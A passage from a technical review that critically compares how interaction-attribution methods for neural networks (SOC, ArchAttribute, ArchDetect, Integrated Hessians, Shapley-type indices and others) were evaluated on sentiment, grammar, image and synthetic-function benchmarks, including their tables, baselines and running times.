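| Integrated Hessians | – | – | 0.13 |
| Shapley interaction index | – | – | −0.02 |

Direct Feed gives the model only the phrase and uses the output as the score. Occlusion removes the phrase from the full sentence.

SOC had a clear lead on BERT but not on the LSTM, where SCD and Direct Feed did equally well. GradSHAP and Integrated Gradients score single words, so a phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, with no separate term for interactions. Yet GradSHAP matched SCD on BERT in the first study, and Integrated Gradients matched it in the second. Most phrases in film reviews evidently have roughly the sentiment their words suggest, so a method can do well on this test without capturing interactions.

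The three methods at the bottom of the last column were unlikely to score well because they measure surpluses, which leave out main effects. If a classifier only added up the sentiment of the words in a text, every surplus would be zero. A method that correctly returned these zeros would have no correlation with the labels, while group contributions could match the labels perfectly.

Tsang and colleagues used only pairs of words to test the methods that could not handle groups of arbitrary size. This put those methods at a further disadvantage, because two-word phrases such as "of the" are often neutral, which leaves less variation in the labels for the scores to match. The 0.29 for Shapley-Taylor and the 0.84 for ArchAttribute therefore measure different quantities on different sets of phrases.

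Even a fair comparison with human labels would measure plausibility, not faithfulness. *ICE* (2026) compared the two for ordinary word scores from GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral models, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The absolute correlation between plausibility and faithfulness was below 0.04 in every case. This may not hold for interaction scores, but it is a good reason not to use human agreement as a substitute for a faithfulness test.

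#### An inconsistency in the word scores

Tsang and colleagues also compared single-word scores with the coefficients of a linear model. The correlation was 0.81 for ArchAttribute, 0.77 for SOC, 0.75 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.17 for the Shapley interaction index.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the definitions. In an explanation of order 2 or higher, Shapley-Taylor gives a single word its dividend, v(i) − v(none), which is also its ArchAttribute score. In an explanation of order 1, it gives the word its Shapley value, as the Shapley interaction index does. Shapley-Taylor should therefore have tied with one of the other two methods. Sampling error or differences in the set-up must account for part of the gap, so small differences elsewhere in the comparison deserve some caution.

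#### The image test

For images, Tsang and colleagues used outlines that people had drawn around objects in MS COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. They scored image segments for ResNet152 and checked whether segments showing the predicted object scored higher than other segments. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a random segment showing the object outscores a random other segment, which would be 0.5 by chance.

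ArchAttribute reached 0.92, followed by Integrated Gradients at 0.79, MAHE and occlusion at 0.71, Shapley-Taylor at 0.63 and the Shapley interaction index at 0.53. These figures again cover only the extreme scores.

ArchAttribute shows the network one object on a black background, which roughly tests whether the network recognises the object by itself. This helps the method's score when the label is the object's name. But if a network identified a hockey puck partly from the player's skates, a faithful explanation would give the skates a high score, and the test would penalise it.

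An appendix plots the text and image results for larger shares of the scores, up to 100%. Tsang and colleagues describe the text results as similar throughout, and ArchAttribute still did well on images when all the scores were included. Its lead therefore doesn't depend entirely on the 10% cut-off.

### Why Direct Feed lost and ArchAttribute won

Direct Feed and ArchAttribute compute nearly the same quantity. Both keep only the phrase and record the model's output. ArchAttribute then subtracts the output on the baseline, but subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change a correlation. The baseline output can vary with sentence length, which might matter a little. On BERT, Direct Feed reached 0.49, well behind SOC, while ArchAttribute reached 0.84 and beat SOC.

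Part of the gap comes from which scores the researchers counted. Dropping the middle of a distribution makes a correlation larger, because the remaining scores are further apart. If scores and labels follow bell curves with a straight-line relationship, keeping the top and bottom 10% has this effect:

| Method | All scores | Predicted for extreme scores | Reported for extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
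| SOC | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Direct Feed | 0.49 | 0.71 | – |

The selection is enough to explain why all three methods tested in both studies did better in the second. It would also raise Direct Feed to about 0.71, still far below ArchAttribute. The selected extremes also depend on the method, so the methods in the last column were scored on different sets of phrases.

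The remaining gap is more likely due to how the two groups hid the other words. For BERT, Jin and colleagues implemented Direct Feed by switching off attention to everything except the phrase and the special first token that BERT uses for classification. Tsang and colleagues left attention on and replaced every word outside the phrase with the token "_", so BERT still received a text of normal length with the phrase in its usual place.

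Two other results from Jin and colleagues support this explanation. On the LSTM, which has no attention to switch off, Direct Feed did as well as SOC, so feeding a model only the phrase can work well. The padded version of SOC matched the labels less well than the sampled version. With a wide enough window, the padded version is ArchAttribute with a different blank token. Changing the token or the classifier may therefore be enough to reverse the ranking.

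The classifiers may also have differed in their training. Jin and colleagues did not train theirs on SST's labelled phrases. Tsang and colleagues describe their training data only as SST, and a widely used edition of that dataset splits the training reviews into phrases. A BERT trained on short phrases would handle a phrase surrounded by blanks much better than one that was not.

The published numbers are not enough to settle any of this. Settling it would require computing all the scores, including Direct Feed and ArchAttribute, on the same phrases with the same classifier. Until someone runs that test, the 0.84 is weak evidence that ArchAttribute's formula is better than SOC's.

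### Four functions with known interactions

To test ArchDetect, Tsang and colleagues wrote four functions of 40 features, with a target of all ones and a baseline of all minus ones. Each function includes the plain sum of the features, which adds main effects but no interactions. The other terms are:

- Function 1: products of two features
- Function 2: two conditions that each require 20 features to have their target values
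- Function 3: one condition that requires 20 features to have their baseline values, and one that requires 20 to have their target values
- Function 4: one condition that requires two target values and one baseline value, and one that requires 20 target values.

A condition adds 1 when met and −1 otherwise. The methods ranked all 780 pairs of features, and AUC measured how consistently they ranked interacting pairs above the others.

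| Method | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | – | – | – |

Two-way ANOVA is a classical statistical test for interactions between pairs of variables. Integrated Hessians needs derivatives, so it could only handle the first function.

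The other methods do much worse than ArchDetect in this test, but the test functions suit ArchDetect perfectly. ArchDetect checks two contexts, the full target and the full baseline, and the pairs inside a 20-feature condition interact only in those two. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose functions suited to these contexts.

The low scores of the Shapley-type indices also result from how they were estimated, not how they are defined. In function 2, the exact Shapley interaction index would rank the pairs perfectly, giving every pair inside a condition 1/19 of that condition's dividend and every other pair zero. But computing the exact index for 40 features takes about a trillion masked inputs, so the test must have used an estimate.

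The result for function 4 fits this explanation. A detector that found the three pairs in the small condition but ranked the 190 pairs in the large one no better than chance would have an AUC of (3 × 1 + 190 × 0.5)/193, or 0.51, which is what both Shapley-type indices scored.

The test shows that a few well-chosen contexts can work better than a random sample when an interaction requires many features at once. It gives little evidence about how often trained networks contain such interactions. ArchDetect would have scored poorly on functions like x₁x₂(1 − x₃)(1 − x₄), where it misses four of the six interacting pairs.

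### Removing interactions and retraining

Janizek and colleagues compared the methods with the same remove-and-retrain test they used for baselines. Each label was a weighted sum of 20 terms with two features each. They removed the terms that a method ranked highest and retrained the network. The better the ranking, the faster the network's error rose as they removed more terms.

To remove an interaction, Janizek and colleagues multiplied its term in the label by random noise instead of changing the inputs, because deleting features can also remove large main effects. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, for example, the only interaction is between x₃ and x₄, but deleting x₁ and x₂ would change the output more. A test that deleted pairs of features would therefore give a higher score to a method that picked the wrong pair.

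The test used five kinds of term: the product, maximum and minimum of the two features, and the cosine and hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of their sum. Integrated Hessians beat ArchDetect, contextual decomposition, Neural Interaction Detection and the plain Hessian on all five. It tied with sampled versions of the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor.

One would expect this tie. When every term has only two features, a pair's surplus is the same in every context, so all the Shapley-type indices give the same result. Integrated Hessians assigns only half of each product to the pair, but the ranking stays the same because that share is the same for every product. The test can't distinguish the methods where their definitions differ, because it has no interactions among three or more features and no products like x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, for which Integrated Hessians assigns the pair a smaller share.

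ArchDetect's worse result is harder to explain. Using only two contexts does not hurt it here, because every context gives the same result. One possible cause is the general form of its formula, which divides each surplus by the distances between the target and baseline values. For a term αx₁x₂ with a baseline of zeros, this division leaves only the coefficient α. ArchDetect would then rank the interactions the same way for every example, even though the sizes of the terms vary.

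The test also removes more than interactions. For x₁ = x₂ = 0.1, the term tanh(x₁ + x₂) is about 0.197, but its surplus against a baseline of zeros is only −0.002, so nearly all of the term consists of main effects. Adding noise to the whole term removes those too, which is the mixing that Janizek and colleagues wanted to avoid. The test therefore partly rewards finding large terms for four of the five kinds of term. The exception is the product, which equals its surplus when the baseline is zeros.

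Neural Interaction Detection had a further disadvantage because it ranks the pairs once for the whole network, while the other methods could rank them separately for each example.

Janizek and colleagues also checked that Integrated Hessians responds to what a network has learned. They compared its scores for a trained network with its scores for a network with random weights and for one trained on shuffled labels. Both rank correlations were 0. This shows that the scores don't depend only on the input, but the test is easy to pass.

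### Running times

Janizek and colleagues timed the methods on networks with 5, 50 and 500 input features. Integrated Hessians was much faster than sampling a Shapley-type index, which did not finish with 500 features. As the number of features grew, Integrated Hessians also became faster than several methods that had been quicker with few features.

A method's speed depends on how easily its operations run in parallel, as well as on how many it needs. ArchDetect and contextual decomposition need a number of runs that grows with the square of the number of features. With 500 features, ArchDetect takes about 250,000 runs per input. Integrated Hessians needs a similar number of operations for each point on its path, but standard software computes its second derivatives in parallel on a graphics processor. The separate runs of the other methods are harder to combine.

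Tsang and colleagues timed the methods one step at a time, which removes that advantage, and described Integrated Hessians as inefficient. Both descriptions can be right, because the method suits a small network with 500 numerical inputs well but is less convenient for language models, where each word enters as hundreds of numbers. A 14-word sentence enters RoBERTa-base as 10,752 numbers, so its matrix of second derivatives has about 116 million entries.

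ArchAttribute needs only two model runs to score a group, so scoring time is hardly a concern. Most of the computation goes into finding the groups. These timings all come from small models on old hardware. For a current language model accessed through an interface, the number of runs is a more useful guide than the time in minutes.

### Networks that learned a grammar

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) compared existing methods and new variants that combined those methods with other baselines. They trained small networks to recognise artificial languages until the networks made no mistakes on training or test data. A network with perfect accuracy must have learned the language's rule, so a faithful method should recover the interactions that the rule requires.

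In the first language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are identical. In the second, called Dyck-2, round and square brackets must nest correctly. For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the others and recorded the position of its true partner. A score of 1 means the partner always ranked first, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

They then applied the methods to RoBERTa, which they used to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. Nobody knows the true interactions there, so they checked whether words interacted most with their parent in a grammatical parse tree. The table gives the results for Dyck-2 and English:

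| Method | Dyck-2: zeros | Dyck-2: other bracket type | Dyck-2: resampled | English: zeros | English: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | – | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – | – |

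Group ablation is occlusion applied to a pair. The column headings show what replaces the missing symbols, and "resampled" means that the replacements are drawn from strings that fit the remaining symbols.

The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of method. A baseline of zeros gave mediocre results on brackets but some of the best results on English. Replacing each bracket with the other type worked perfectly. The string ([]) illustrates why, if the output is 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Replacing both round brackets gives [[]], which is still valid, but replacing only one makes the string invalid. With the square brackets kept, the surplus of the matching round brackets is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets that don't match, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the other two are kept. Averaged over all contexts, the Shapley interaction index is 4/3 for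 a matching pair and 1/3 for any other pair.

Jumelet and Zuidema point out that English words have no such opposite. The same example also makes group ablation's perfect score look odd, because removing a matching pair changes nothing, while removing any other pair breaks the string. Group ablation can therefore pick out the matching pairs only because they have the *smallest* effect.

Archipelago and Integrated Hessians were unreliable in Jumelet and Zuidema's tests, but they did not always fail, so the paper overstates its results when it concludes that they consistently fail. For the language with two identical symbols, Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 when the baselines were valid strings and 0.31 when they were invalid, while Archipelago scored 0.24 with valid strings and 1.00 with invalid ones.

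Archipelago was also at a disadvantage on brackets. One wrong bracket makes the string invalid, so every pair interacts to some degree, and merging the pairs tends to put the whole string into one group. A similar problem arises in the English test, where one word can be the parent of several others, so Jumelet and Zuidema left Archipelago out of it.

Of the tests so far, the grammar test is the most credible measure of faithfulness, because the researchers know the rule and the network learned it. Its weakness is that the results did not carry over to English, where scores were above chance but far from 1 and fell as sentences got longer. Either the methods missed interactions in RoBERTa, or RoBERTa relies less on parse trees than the test assumes.

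### Newer tests of faithfulness

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared explanations that score single tokens with ones that score pairs of tokens and ones that score pairs of longer spans. They explained predictions by the language models BERT and BART on two tasks that require comparing two texts: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and checking a claim against evidence.

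Longer spans contain more words, which would give them an unfair advantage in a deletion test. Sun and colleagues therefore gave every explanation the same number of distinct tokens. The results were mixed:

- Deleting the top tokens changed the prediction most often when the explanation scored single tokens.
- Keeping only the top tokens preserved the prediction best when the explanation scored pairs of spans.
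- Both types of interaction explanation agreed better with human annotations than single tokens did.
- Pairs of spans gave the most help to a second model that had to predict the first model's answers.

The last result is the most interesting because it measures whether an explanation contains usable information about the model. However, the second model was a substitute for a person and had the same architecture as the model it was predicting. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this framework, including the equal number of tokens.

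Sun and colleagues didn't test SOC, contextual decomposition or Archipelago, so their results compare types of explanation and don't rank the methods in this literature. Deletion tests also don't check whether an explanation identifies the right interactions. If two explanations list the same four words but disagree about which of them interact, deleting the words gives both the same score. The tests of SPEX and ProxySPEX are stricter because the surrogate has to predict outputs on new masks, which requires getting the combinations right.

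The same limitation applies to the most recent image test. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses second derivatives to find interacting pixels and then scores them in sets. The paper compares this method with Archipelago and others by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from their surroundings, plus some noise. In this test, a larger loss of accuracy means a better explanation. The table shows the results for four networks on ImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird photographs.

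| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Birds, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Birds, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
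| Birds, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

MoXI estimates Shapley-type interactions between image patches. H-Sets ranked first in every row of the results table, though its designers ran the test. Archipelago did better than Integrated Gradients on three of the four ImageNet networks but worse on all four bird networks, in one case by 0.61 to 0.06.

The size of the image segments may explain part of this. Archipelago gives each segment a single score, but telling bird species apart can depend on a small detail such as the colour of a beak. This is a weakness of the segments, and the interactions Archipelago found may still be sound. Integrated Gradients, which ignores interactions, came within 0.05 of H-Sets on every bird network, so fine detail seems to matter more than interactions on this measure.

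H-Sets is also slow. With five sets, an explanation of the VGG bird classifier took 25 seconds on average.

### What people find useful

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets people choose the word groups themselves. It computes a Shapley value for each group, then removes or adds the groups in order of their scores and plots how the language model's answer changes. In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to someone who dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences gave only a rough idea of the model's reasoning. Scoring phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately showed that the model had used the relevant facts, and raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96.

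Ten people made explanations with the tool. Four machine-learning experts then each looked at ten sets of three explanations and picked the most helpful one in each set. They chose the explanations with human-made groups 64% of the time, those from MExGen 28% of the time and those from PartitionSHAP 8% of the time. MExGen and PartitionSHAP are both automatic methods. MExGen starts with large units of text and subdivides the most important ones.

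The human-made groups did best on HotpotQA, where they won 75% of the comparisons. Boyle and colleagues suggest that people can divide such texts into separate facts, while the automatic methods produce unnatural fragments. On a prompt-engineering task, PartitionSHAP won half of the comparisons.

With three options, random choice would give each method about a third, so 64% is a large lead. But the result reflects the preferences of only four people, a limitation that Boyle and colleagues acknowledge. The experts judged which explanation best informed them about the model's logic, but the study didn't test whether they could then predict what the model would do. It also didn't include SOC, ArchDetect or any other method that detects interactions. The result is stronger evidence for letting users adjust the groups than for any way of scoring them.

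Letting users choose groups can also require many language model responses. CafGa collects ten responses to every masked input because it estimates probabilities from the answers. The standard limit in the SHAP software is 2,048 masked inputs plus two per group, so 20 groups could take almost 21,000 responses. Boyle and colleagues use fewer responses in the interactive version so that users don't wait too long.

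Showing people the interactions themselves is harder. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that displays how a prediction changes as a user adds features to a subset. The participants in its user study, all very experienced with machine learning, quickly understood the display for one feature but found the display of interaction effects the most difficult part. If experts struggle to read interaction effects, people in user studies may prefer group contributions partly because those are easier to read.
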